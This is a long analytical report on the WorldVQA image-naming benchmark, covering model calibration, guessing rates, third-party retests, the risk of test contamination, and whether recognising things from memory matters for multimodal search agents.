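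But reinforcement learning doesn't always make stated confidence worse. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length and uses the image while reasoning, was the best-calibrated model overall in the tests by Xuan and colleagues. They suggest that training for reasoning can improve a model's assessment of its own answers. The evidence from pairs of similar models is weaker. The reasoning version of Kimi-VL had an ECE of 43.3 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 49.2 for the ordinary version, but it did worse on VisualSimpleQA, with 47.6 points compared with 42.1. On WorldVQA, the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B had an ECE 4.2 points lower than the Instruct version, a small improvement on a very large error. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, and companies rarely publish that in enough detail to check.

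The best evidence on multimodal models comes from Xiao and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-VL-4B to state separate confidence levels for what it saw and for its reasoning. They rewarded both correct answers and accurate confidence. Across the thirteen tests, average ECE fell from 42.1 to 9.8 points and average AUROC rose from 52% to 76%. The starting ECE may be slightly too high, because on two tests it is larger than overconfidence alone could produce. Capping those two figures at that maximum would lower the starting average to about 38 points, which still leaves a large improvement.

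The trained model also responded better to missing information. When the researchers removed the picture from maths problems that depended on it, the original model's average stated confidence fell only from 93% to 70%, while the trained model's fell from 83% to 22%.

These results show that better rewards can reduce overconfidence, but they don't show that poor rewards caused it on WorldVQA. None of the thirteen tests consists of naming rare things. The improvement was also uneven. On MMMU-Pro, where the trained model was right only 46% of the time, its ECE was still 33.5 points.

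The trained model may also have reached its low ECE without checking its own work. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) took the original Qwen3-VL-4B and the version Xiao and colleagues had trained, replaced each model's written description of a maths picture with a very different one, and measured how much its confidence changed. Confidence barely changed in about 40% of comparisons for the original model and in 82% to 90% for the trained one. When they hid all of the written reasoning, confidence went up. Confidence also did not consistently fall after a model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

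Yang and colleagues point out that a model could get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. This would also explain how the AUROC could rise so much while the stated confidence depended little on the reasoning. Learning this would be useful on WorldVQA, where a model that stated 90% for famous landmarks and 30% for obscure birds would be far better than one that stated 95% for both. But the user still couldn't tell from the stated confidence which of two obscure birds the model had named correctly.

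### Whether models hold better information than they state

The experiment measured only the confidence score that each model wrote down, so it doesn't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that current models lack "a reliable internal barometer" of what they know. A model also assigns a probability to every token it produces, and those probabilities may be a better guide to what it knows.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small multimodal models on images with six kinds of realistic damage. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, while their stated confidence did no better than chance.

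Two studies of language models suggest how this can happen. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in the models' internal states, but the direction representing it was almost unrelated to the one representing stated confidence (cosine similarity below 0.04). Calibration improved substantially when the researchers adjusted the internal states so that stated confidence matched the accuracy signal. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) located a small set of components in the middle and later layers of two models that raise stated confidence. Intervening on these components also improved calibration.

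Internal probabilities can also fail to track accuracy on images. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added increasing noise to the important parts of a picture. Accuracy fell sharply, but a confidence measure based on token probabilities hardly changed. That measure averages over the whole response, so many predictable words can mask uncertainty about the few that matter. This may explain part of the disagreement with the study of damaged images.

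Kimi K2.5 and the Qwen models have public weights, so outside researchers could compare the confidence these models state on WorldVQA with the probabilities they assign to the tokens in each name they give. If the probabilities were lower for wrong names than for right ones, the main fault would lie in how the models report their uncertainty. If the probabilities were equally high for both, Zhou and colleagues would have a stronger case.

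### Guessing on a text test in autumn 2026

Newer results are available for a related behaviour, which is how often a model guesses when it could admit that it doesn't know. AA-Omniscience, a text test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

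The test came out in November 2025. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro led, but its hallucination rate was 88%, meaning that when it didn't give the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one.

A year later, some models guessed far less. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. These rates are not strictly comparable with the 88% because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. The change also lowered most models' overall scores, but the firm warns that this doesn't mean the models got worse. The same selection effect complicates WorldVQA.

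Not every model improved. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 68% of answers right, and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 22% of its answers must have been wrong, and its hallucination rate was roughly 69% (22 / 32). By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 59% right but about 5% wrong, which gave it the highest net score, 54.

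Like a good ECE, a low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much or is useful. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. In September, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters.

By the same formula, Gemini 3 Pro's rate on WorldVQA would be about 99% and GPT-5.1's about 78%. The comparison is rough, because WorldVQA counts overly general answers as wrong and its main prompt doesn't mention that models can pass. Still, the fall from 88% to 4% within one company's models suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing when they try.

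AA-Omniscience results don't establish that the newer models state accurate confidence when they name what is in a picture. The benchmark uses no images, and a model may decline more often but still state 95% confidence for every answer it gives. The forced-answer version of WorldVQA requires an answer to every question, so it can't show whether models have learned to decline when they don't recognise something.

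## Retests by other laboratories and on newer models

Because Moonshot graded its own test, the most direct check on its scores is a retest by another company. ByteDance, whose Seed models compete with Moonshot's Kimi, published one in February 2026, about two weeks after the test came out. *Seed2.0*, ByteDance's release page for a new family of models, gives WorldVQA scores for seven models, three of which Moonshot had tested.

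### Two companies with nearly the same scores

ByteDance's results almost match Moonshot's. Gemini 3 Pro scored 47.5% in ByteDance's run and 47.4% in Moonshot's, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 36.6% and 36.8%, gaps of about three and six questions out of 3,000. GPT-5.2 scored 26.3% and 28.0%, a gap of about 51 questions that may come from a difference in settings. ByteDance apparently ran the test itself, since it marks scores taken from technical reports with an asterisk and no WorldVQA score has one.

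Test results do not always agree this closely. In *JFinBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge in Japanese, Kimi K2.6 scored 43.9 with one piece of agent software and 74.7 with another. WorldVQA results are easier to reproduce because the model needs only a picture and a question.

Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2.5* that GPT-5.2 gave empty responses. If these were the main reason for the model's score of 28.0%, a run without them would have scored higher, but ByteDance's retest produced a lower score. Either ByteDance had the same problem, or GPT-5.2 really was weak at naming things.

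Moonshot therefore did not make Kimi look good by understating the scores of these three rivals. But ByteDance did not test Kimi K2.5, so its tests could not have revealed an error that raised only Kimi's score of 46.3%. Anyone with enough computing power could check that score, since the model's weights are public.

A second run also cannot reveal faults in the questions. Both companies used Moonshot's pictures and reference answers, so a wrong reference answer would lower a model's score in both runs. Any advantage that the screening, Gemini's audit or the large share of Chinese questions gave to particular models would also be present in both. ByteDance is not neutral about the Chinese questions, because its own models may benefit from them too.

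ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Pro came first with 49.9%, about 72 questions ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. That lead is larger than chance would explain if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 1,350 questions, which seems likely.

Surprisingly, Seed2.0 Mini, the smallest model in the family, outscored the larger Seed2.0 Lite, 47.6% to 44.0%. The gap of about 108 questions is too large to be chance. Mini also did slightly better than Lite on SimpleVQA and on VideoSimpleQA, a test of factual questions about videos, while Lite was well ahead on MMMU-Pro (76.0% to 71.4%). ByteDance does not explain these differences. Gu and colleagues had found that size is a poor guide to recognition across model families, and these scores suggest it can also be a poor guide within one family.

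### Naming things compared with knowing facts in text

ByteDance's page also includes scores on SimpleQA Verified, a text-only test of short factual questions, so readers can compare how well the same models answer factual questions in text with how well they name what is in pictures.

| Model | WorldVQA | SimpleVQA | SimpleQA Verified (text only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 49.9 | 71.4 | 36.0 |
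| Seed2.0 Mini | 47.6 | 68.7 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5 | 69.7 | 72.1 |
| Seed2.0 Lite | 44.0 | 67.2 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.6 | 57.9 | 48.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.3 | 54.1 | 36.8 |

The models rank in the same order on the two visual tests, except that Gemini 3 Pro and Seed2.0 Mini swap places, but their order on the text test is very different. Seed2.0 Pro and GPT-5.2 do about equally well on text facts, but Seed2.0 Pro names almost twice as many things. Seed2.0 Mini matches Gemini 3 Pro on WorldVQA but scores only about a quarter as high on text facts.

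Language can't explain this for Seed2.0 Mini, even though SimpleQA Verified is in English and more than a third of WorldVQA is in Chinese. If Gemini got 47.5% of the 1,874 English questions right, and Mini was as far behind on these as it is on text facts, Mini would have got about 12% of them right, or 233. It got about 1,428 right in total, so it would have needed about 1,195 correct answers to the Chinese questions, but there are only 1,126.

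Differences in how readily the models guess could explain some of the spread on the text test. Even so, knowing many facts in text evidently does not enable a model to name what it sees. Mini, conversely, can name many things but recalls few facts. This fits the view that naming depends heavily on training that links pictures to names, although ByteDance discloses too little about its training to confirm it.

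The difference between a model's scores on text facts and on WorldVQA doesn't show how much pictures hurt its performance. The two tests ask about different things of different rarity, and Moonshot deliberately removed questions that were easy for its screening models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on text facts and 47.5% on WorldVQA, about 25 points lower. Seed2.0 Pro scored 14 points higher on WorldVQA than on text facts, and it makes no sense to attribute that gain to having to look at a picture.

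Subtracting WorldVQA scores from SimpleVQA scores is no better. Some sample questions in *SimpleVQA* ask how many people are visible, what colour a bicycle is, or where a frisbee is in relation to a man. A model can answer these without naming anything unusual. The difference between the two scores therefore also reflects how hard each set of questions is.

Zhou and colleagues write that performance on nature and culture "lags significantly behind text-only equivalents", but they report no text-only scores. To support the claim, they would have to ask models about the same birds and antiquities in words, as Wang and colleagues did with VisualSimpleQA's paired questions.

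### The first scores above 50%

Models passed 50% on the ordinary version of WorldVQA before Moonshot published any forced-answer scores. A later edition of ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* lists an updated Seed2.0 Lite, dated 28 April, at 50.2%. *Seed2.1*, from June, lists Seed2.1 Pro at 53.0%. The April score is only about six questions above half, well within the 1.8-point margin of error, but the June score is above half by more than that margin.

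ByteDance also retested its competitors' models each time, which shows how several companies' models changed over four months. The table lists ByteDance's highest-scoring model on each date and the newest model it tested from each competitor.

| Company | February 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 49.9 (Seed2.0 Pro) | 50.2 (Seed2.0 Lite) | 53.0 (Seed2.1 Pro) |
| Google | 47.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 44.4 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 44.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
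| Anthropic | 36.6 (Claude Opus 4.5) | – | 35.9 (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| OpenAI | 26.3 (GPT-5.2) | 30.2 (GPT-5.4) | 34.6 (GPT-5.5) |

Newer models were not always better at naming what an image shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 3 points below its predecessor, and a faulty run is unlikely to explain the drop because the April and June figures were nearly identical. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.5, although its MMMU-Pro score in ByteDance's tables was 3.2 points higher. OpenAI's models showed the opposite pattern, gaining 8.3 points on WorldVQA between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 but less than 2 on MMMU-Pro.

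The design of the test may explain Gemini's fall. Gemini 3 Pro had audited the questions, and if the audit removed things that this model in particular couldn't recognise, it would have gained an advantage that its successor only partly shared. But Google may also have changed the training data or the way the model phrases its answers, and no published evidence distinguishes between these explanations.

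### The forced-answer scores of July 2026

In July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and reported scores for it and four competitors on WorldVQA ForceAnswer, each averaged over three runs.

| Model | Company | WorldVQA ForceAnswer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 56.7 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 38.5 |

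Moonshot AI doesn't define the variant in the announcement or in the model card published with the weights. The name suggests that the prompt instructs the model to answer even when unsure. Moonshot may have used a prompt similar to the one in the February confidence test, which asked for a "best guess". Moonshot also doesn't say whether the questions are the same 3,000, but the estimates below assume that they are.

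The table lists Claude Fable 5 as running "with fallback". In one coding test in the same announcement, this meant that requests Fable 5 refused went to Claude Opus 4.8. If the same happened on WorldVQA, some answers came from Opus 4.8, which scored only 39.1%. The number was probably small, because a model is unlikely to refuse questions about pictures of birds and logos.

The February results show roughly how much forcing an answer could add. It turns skipped questions into guesses, so

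forced accuracy = accuracy + share skipped × share of those guesses that are right

If a model's guesses were as accurate as its other answers, its forced accuracy would equal its published score for correct given attempted. That assumption is probably too generous, and the last column of the table uses an even more generous one, that every guess is right.

| Model | Accuracy in February | Skipped | If guesses did as well as other answers | If every guess were right |
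|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 | 0.6 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3 | 2.1 | 47.3 | 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 | 3.4 | 38.1 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 29.5 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 | 40.8 |

Even in the last column, no model reaches 50%, and the same is true of the other eleven models in the February table. Guessing on the skipped questions would therefore not have brought any of them to 50%. Most models would realistically gain about one percentage point, though GPT-5.1 is a clear exception.

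These estimates don't account for the possibility that a prompt demanding a definite name might also turn some overly general answers, such as "flower", into correct species names. The judge counts overly general answers as wrong, not skipped, so the February figures can't show how many points this could add.

GPT-5.5 is the only model scored on both versions, with 34.6% in ByteDance's ordinary run and 38.5% in Moonshot's run, which required an answer to every question. If its guesses were as accurate as its other answers, skipping about 10% of the questions in the ordinary run would explain the whole difference. That rate is plausible for an OpenAI model, since GPT-5.2 skipped 5.4% and GPT-5.1 skipped 16.3%. However, Moonshot's score for GPT-5.2 was also 1.7 points above ByteDance's, even though neither run forced it to answer, so part of the gap may come from the two companies' settings.

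Kimi K3's score is too close to 50% to tell whether it would have passed that mark on the ordinary version. If it skipped 2.1% of the questions, as Kimi K2.5 did, and would have answered those as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 49.9%. Claude Fable 5 would have had to skip about 12% of the questions to fall below 50%.

Kimi K3 scored only about 4 points above Kimi K2.5's estimated forced score of 47.3%, although it has 2.8 trillion parameters and K2.5 has roughly one trillion. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only about a point above the estimate for Opus 4.5. Fable 5 scored nearly 18 points above Opus 4.8 on the same test, even though the two are only 2.3 points apart on MMMU-Pro. Large gains in naming are therefore possible, but Anthropic's scores do not show what produced this one.

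The forced version makes models easier to compare because it removes most of the differences in how willing they are to guess. It would be even more useful if Moonshot published the prompt and ran the February models on it.

No WorldVQA scores appear to be public for the leading models of autumn 2026, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Gemini 4 models and the GPT-6 models. The July figures are the latest for the largest models, so they may understate what the best models can now do. All the scores for large models come from Moonshot and ByteDance, and each company's best model ranks first or second in its own tables.

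### What public release does to later scores

Before the release, Moonshot removed pictures that had near-copies in two large public collections, but that can't keep the test out of the training data of later models. The pictures, questions and answers are now on Hugging Face, and EvalScope offers the test to anyone who uses its software. A developer that gathers training data from the web could accidentally collect the answers.

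Outsiders can hardly check whether a model has been trained on WorldVQA's questions. NVIDIA lists the size of Kimi K3's training data, and how it was collected and labelled, as undisclosed. Moonshot had all the questions before anyone else, so it would need to take particular care to keep them out of its own training data.

A small leak would be enough to distort comparisons. If a model would score *s* without a leak and has memorised a random share *m* of the answers, its score becomes

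s + m × (1 − s)

If *s* is 47.3%, memorising 7% of the questions, or about 210, would raise the score to 51.0%, which would account for the whole estimated gain from Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K3. Nothing suggests that Kimi K3 did memorise them, but its score alone can't rule it out. A model that had memorised the entire set would score close to 100%, and all the published scores are too low for that.

Seed2.0 Pro's 49.9% is one of the scores less likely to reflect training on leaked answers, because ByteDance released the model so soon after the questions came out. Seed2.0 Lite's rise from 44.0% in February to 50.2% in April is more suspect, since the answers were public throughout. In ByteDance's results, Lite's errors fell by about 11% on WorldVQA, 17% on SimpleVQA and 15% on VideoSimpleQA. This is somewhat reassuring, because if only WorldVQA had leaked, Lite should have improved unusually much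 on that test, and it improved least there. But the other two tests are also public, so all three could have leaked.

Developers can also tune a model to the test without training on its pictures, for example by collecting many photographs of each thing in the list of reference answers. The model would then recognise those 3,000 things, such as the Chestnut Shortwing. But the score is informative because they stand in for a far larger number of rare things, and the model would be no better at naming the rest. Collecting pictures of rare birds, buildings and products more broadly would also raise the score, and the test is supposed to encourage this kind of improvement.

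Researchers could detect a model that had memorised the original pictures by testing it on new photographs of the same things, because its accuracy would drop. That test would not detect a model trained on many photographs of everything in the answer list, so researchers would also need new questions about different things that are equally rare.

Moonshot may already have suitable questions, because it removed some of the easy ones at random and they are not in the public set. They should be about as difficult as the easy questions it kept. A new model that did much better on the published easy questions than on the removed ones would probably have benefited from a leak or from tuning. An outside laboratory would have to run the comparison for Moonshot's own models, because the company has had both sets from the start.

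Another option is to replace the questions regularly. *JFinBench* takes its questions from the latest certification exams so that researchers can keep refreshing it. WorldVQA could not just switch to the latest phones and films, because they would be too new for many models to have learned. The replacements would have to be old, rare things, and people would have to choose and check them by hand again.

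## Whether naming things matters for search and agent tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools, such as a search engine or a program that crops images. Moonshot AI called better performance on WorldVQA "a necessary step for the next generation of AI agents". In the paper, Zhou and colleagues were more careful, and called it an open question whether models that are better at naming things also do better on complex practical tasks.

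Many tasks depend on the name of something in a picture, because an agent needs the name to look up everything else. But WorldVQA measures only whether a model can produce the name from parametric memory, and an agent may be able to find it by searching instead. In an example from *ToolSmith* (2026), an agent had to answer a question about a donation by the person in a photograph. It searched the web before working out who the person was, and wrongly credited the donation to Eric Schmidt. When it had a tool that identified the person first, a single text search gave the right answer.

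### Failures that begin with a misidentified picture

The best evidence for Moonshot's claim comes from *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a set of 209 tasks built from real photos and screenshots. One task is to find the flooring that matches a photo and work out what it would cost to cover a room. An expert needs about half an hour per task. Fourteen models attempted the tasks, with up to 30 turns to search the web, search for images, open pages and run code. Gemini 3 Pro did best, solving 57 tasks (27.3%). GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each solved 51 (24.4%).

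The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash read the records of four models' failed attempts and label each one as a tool failure, a visual misidentification, an invented fact, a calculation error, a misread instruction, or something else. Visual misidentification was the most common label for all four models, and invented facts came second.

This is weaker support for Moonshot than it first appears. The label also covers misreading the text on a package, miscounting objects and missing a small indicator, none of which WorldVQA tests. Su and colleagues rejected photos of single landmarks, which are typical WorldVQA pictures, in favour of cluttered scenes. And a label only records where an attempt went wrong, so an agent that recognised everything in the picture could still have failed at a later step.

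Still, some of the failures are clearly failures to name something. One task shows a university basketball arena and asks which one it is. The reference answer is "UNC". Gemini 3 Pro cropped the logo on the floor and searched for matching images, then tried a second crop, but found no matches. A web search for arenas with exposed roof trusses and a running track produced only general lists, and a third image search, with a sharpened crop, also found nothing. The model then guessed the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota. It used its last three searches to look for pictures to compare with that guess, and settled on St. Thomas because the roofs and tracks looked alike. A model that recognized the arena by sight would not have needed any of the eleven tool calls.

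In another task, the model failed to recognise the writer Donna Tartt in a bookshop window. It then compared how long books by other authors had stayed on the bestseller list and answered with Anthony Doerr. Here too the wrong name led to the wrong searches. But WorldVQA's headline scores leave out people, so they wouldn't predict this failure.

### How a search can supply the missing name

A text search needs words, so a model that can't name a thing has little to type. Reverse image search avoids this problem by taking a picture as the query and returning similar pictures, along with the pages they appear on. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents*, give an example in which an agent has to say where a photo was taken:

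1. The agent zooms in on the mountains and saves the crop as a new image.
2. It runs a visual search on the crop, which returns a possible name and a clearer photo.
3. It searches the web to check the name.
4. It zooms in on the clearer photo and decides that the place is Zheduo Mountain Pass.

Comparing pictures at the end of a search is important because the first name may be wrong. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name a laboratory instrument with a silver frame and dark perforated plates. It first searched using a written description of the object and settled on a plate holder for the FastPrep-96 machine. Photos of that product showed blue aluminium, so the agent reconsidered. A reverse image search then returned a German listing that seemed to match exactly, and a product page and a research paper confirmed that the object was Pohl's grain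 cutter, which laboratories use to test barley. The model could identify the instrument without already knowing it because it noticed that the first product was the wrong colour.

One way the method can fail is that the search may return nothing useful, as in the arena example. This probably happens more often with people's own photos than with pictures from the web. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-DeepResearch Benchmark*, tested letting a model search with the whole picture. On an older test called MMSearch, this raised Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy from 18.7% to 36.3%. On their own test, which excludes things that are easy to find this way, accuracy rose only from 3.8% to 5.2%. They explain that on older tests the search often returns a near-copy of the picture, with the name in the title.

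Rerunning WorldVQA with search allowed would raise the same problem, because many of its pictures came from websites and the whole public set is now online with its answers. A high score might just mean that the search engine had found the original page.

An agent may also find the right answer and reject it. In one case Wu and colleagues describe, a reverse image search returned the exact photo the agent was looking at, from a museum collection that calls the object a photosynthometer. The agent had already decided the object was a chemistry set and kept that answer. In another, GPT-5.5 found the original photo of a Leitz camera accessory with the correct model, OOTGU, in the caption, but it chose a similar model, OOBAZ, and reported high confidence.

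An agent can have the right name and still give the wrong answer. *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026) reports a failure in which an image search correctly identified the musician Dan Reeder, but the agent then compared track lists and picked the wrong song.

### How much search helps

Wu and colleagues released VisSearch-Bench in November 2026. It has 204 tasks, and a typical one takes about 17 steps. Without tools, the best of sixteen models solved 6.4% of the tasks. Seven of the models also ran as agents in a standard loop called ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool use. Kimi K3 did best, fully solving 54 tasks (26.47%), and GPT-5.5 solved 52.

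The most relevant part for WorldVQA is a group of 34 tasks about things that are easily confused with something else. At least some of these are plain naming questions, like the one about the grain cutter. None of the sixteen models solved any of the 34 from memory, partly because the researchers aimed to exclude tasks that a model could answer from what it already knows. With search, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each solved 15 (44%), and Kimi K3 solved 14. The results with search show that it can often make up for missing knowledge, even for a model with only 27 billion parameters.

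The researchers also varied what the agent could do, which gives better evidence about cause than comparing different models. All the agents saw the pictures in the task itself. The figures are the percentage of all 204 tasks solved.

| Model | No tools | Web search and pages | Image search added, results described in words | Agent can view results and crop images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
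| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 2.0 | 8.3 | 14.7 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.0 | 12.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

Most of the benefit of image search came from the descriptions alone. The benefit was much larger for the two stronger models, so image search seems to help only a model that can make use of the results. AgentVista shows a similar pattern. When Su and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro search tools but no image processing, it solved 55 tasks, compared with 38 without any tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28 in both cases. Gemini is also far better than Claude at naming things on WorldVQA, so good recognition may help an agent search well, although the two models differ in many other ways.

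Zeng and colleagues tried to measure the intermediate step directly. Each of their 2,000 questions starts from something in a picture and asks for a related fact, such as the birth year of a building's architect. They define entity recall as the share of questions for which the agent's searches found the things the answer depends on, as judged by a language model. The table shows results, in percent, on a smaller subset of the questions.

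| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Entity recall with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5 | 9.5 | 20.4 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.9 | 20.8 | 17.6 |
| Vision-DeepResearch-8B | 3.2 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| Vision-DeepResearch-30B | 4.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |

Models with higher entity recall tend to have higher accuracy, but on a given question an agent can succeed on one measure and fail on the other. GPT-5 must have answered at least 6.4% of the questions correctly without its searches finding everything needed (20.4% accuracy minus 14.0% entity recall). It may have recognised some things without searching, or guessed. Vision-DeepResearch-30B must have found everything needed but answered incorrectly on at least 7.2% of the questions. Entity recall therefore measures how well an agent searches, not how well it recognises things.

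The last two rows are the strongest evidence against the idea that agents need a large memory for names. Both models were specially trained to search. The smaller one scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory, but beat it by 10 points with search. Some of the researchers who built the test also built these two agents, so results from elsewhere are useful. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to search and raised its score on the same benchmark from 4.2% to 20.4%. *SearchEyes* (Jiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 27-billion-parameter search agent is competitive with Gemini 3.1 Pro on two other tests.

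Memory still has advantages over search. On the geography questions of *MMSearch-Plus* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 31.2% without search, while people with an ordinary web browser scored 20.3%. Remembering a name is also faster and cheaper than making a dozen tool calls.

Search is most useful for things newer than a model's training data, but how well it works depends on the language. On *Worldwide LiveVQA*, where models without search did about as well as chance, those that could search were nearly twice as accurate in English as in the other nine languages. This matters for WorldVQA's rarer subjects, since the best page about a Chinese antiquity is probably in Chinese. The researchers also trained models on the new material, which helped them recall more, but rephrasing the question or rotating the picture could undo the gain.

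### WorldVQA scores compared with agent scores

If naming things from memory were essential for agents, models with high WorldVQA scores should also do well on agent tasks. Five models have scores on both WorldVQA and AgentVista.

| Model | WorldVQA accuracy | AgentVista accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 12.9% |
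| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 17.7% |

The correlation between the five models' scores on WorldVQA and AgentVista, calculated for this report, is 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation. With so few models, it is not statistically significant at the 95% level, which would require a correlation above 0.88. The gaps between models also don't match well across the two benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 19 points on WorldVQA but by only six tasks on AgentVista.

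The link is even weaker for a newer pair of models. Kimi K3 scored 51.0% on the forced-answer version of WorldVQA, and GPT-5.5 38.5%. On VisSearch-Bench, they were only two tasks apart as ReAct agents, and GPT-5.5 was also ahead on partial credit, with 49.5% against 38.6%. Kimi K3's 12.5-point lead in naming evidently helped it little once both models could search.

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. Companies that train on more pictures usually also have more computing power and better training for tool use, so their models may do well on both tests for reasons unrelated to naming. To isolate the effect of naming, researchers would have to vary only whether the agent has the name. *SimpleVQA* did this for short factual questions by giving the model the name as a hint. An agent version could run each task three times, once with the name supplied, once with search but no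 name, and once with neither. If agents did as well with search as with the name supplied, they would not need to recall the name from memory, though doing so would save time.

*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025), an earlier English version of Worldwide LiveVQA, has paired questions that could provide a simpler check. One question asks what a picture shows, and the other takes further steps to answer. Researchers could count how often a model that fails the first also fails the second on the same picture. That would be better than comparing whole models, although an obscure subject could make both questions hard.

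### When a model decides to search

Search can only make up for poor memory if the model uses it. The instructions for an agent in *TAR* (2026) tell it to run an image search when the question depends on identifying something and it "cannot confidently recognize it from the image alone". This is a sensible rule for a model with accurate confidence. If *p* is the chance of being right from memory, *s* the chance of being right after a search, and *c* the cost of searching, measured as a share of the value of a correct answer, then searching is worthwhile when

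p < s − c

Suppose search gives the right name 80% of the time, and each search subtracts 5% of the value of a correct answer. The model should then search whenever its chance of being right without searching is below 75%, but it has to estimate that chance. In Moonshot's test, Gemini 3 Pro stated at least 95% confidence in more than 85% of cases, so if it had relied on that confidence, it would have searched for fewer than 15% of the pictures. If 52.6% of its answers were wrong, as in the main test, at least 71% of those wrong answers would have gone unchecked ((52.6 − 15) / 52.6).

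This calculation assumes that a model's stated confidence determines whether it searches. That is plausible but unproven, because the Moonshot test gave models no search tools. Studies of real agents offer some indirect support. All the models in *MMSearch-Plus* ran more text searches than image searches, and image search was the least-used tool for every model in AgentVista. *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search* (2026) lists six types of failure, including "modality shortcut", in which an agent barely uses the picture and may answer from memory without calling any image-related tool.

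In one VisSearch-Bench task, GPT-5.5 had to identify a motorcycle, find the manufacturer's category for it, and pick out models in that category with gold or red fork tubes. When its reverse image search failed with a technical error, it assumed that the motorcycle was a Honda Rebel, which is a cruiser, instead of trying the search again. It looked up prices and photos of other Honda cruisers, found none with the right forks, and reported that no model qualified, without going back to check whether the motorcycle was a Rebel.

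Zeng and colleagues call this behaviour "lazy search". With search, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 21.2%, ahead of GPT-5 (19.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2%), and they suggest that models with more knowledge rely too much on what they already know. Their figures give little support to that explanation, because all three models scored between 8.2% and 9.5% without search. They also infer the laziness from accuracy and don't report how often each model searched.

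In a more convincing follow-up experiment, they instructed the same models to crop the picture, search repeatedly and check the results. Gemini's accuracy rose from 16.2% to 30.0%, GPT-5's from 19.2% to 26.6% and Qwen's from 21.2% to 27.4%. Gemini could evidently search much better than it did by default. The instructions changed both how often and how carefully the models searched, so the experiment can't show which change mattered, or whether overconfidence had caused the poor searching.

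Some agents have the opposite fault. *Act Wisely* (2026) describes open models that call tools whenever they are available, even when they could answer directly. More tool use doesn't reliably help. In AgentVista, GPT-5.1 averaged 17 turns per task and solved fewer tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged fewer than seven.

Training can address both faults if it accounts for what the model already knows. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) estimated how familiar a model was with the knowledge each question required, and used the estimates to build training data that teaches it to search only when necessary. A model can learn from these estimates that it often gets rare birds wrong, even if it would have stated 95% confidence in every name.
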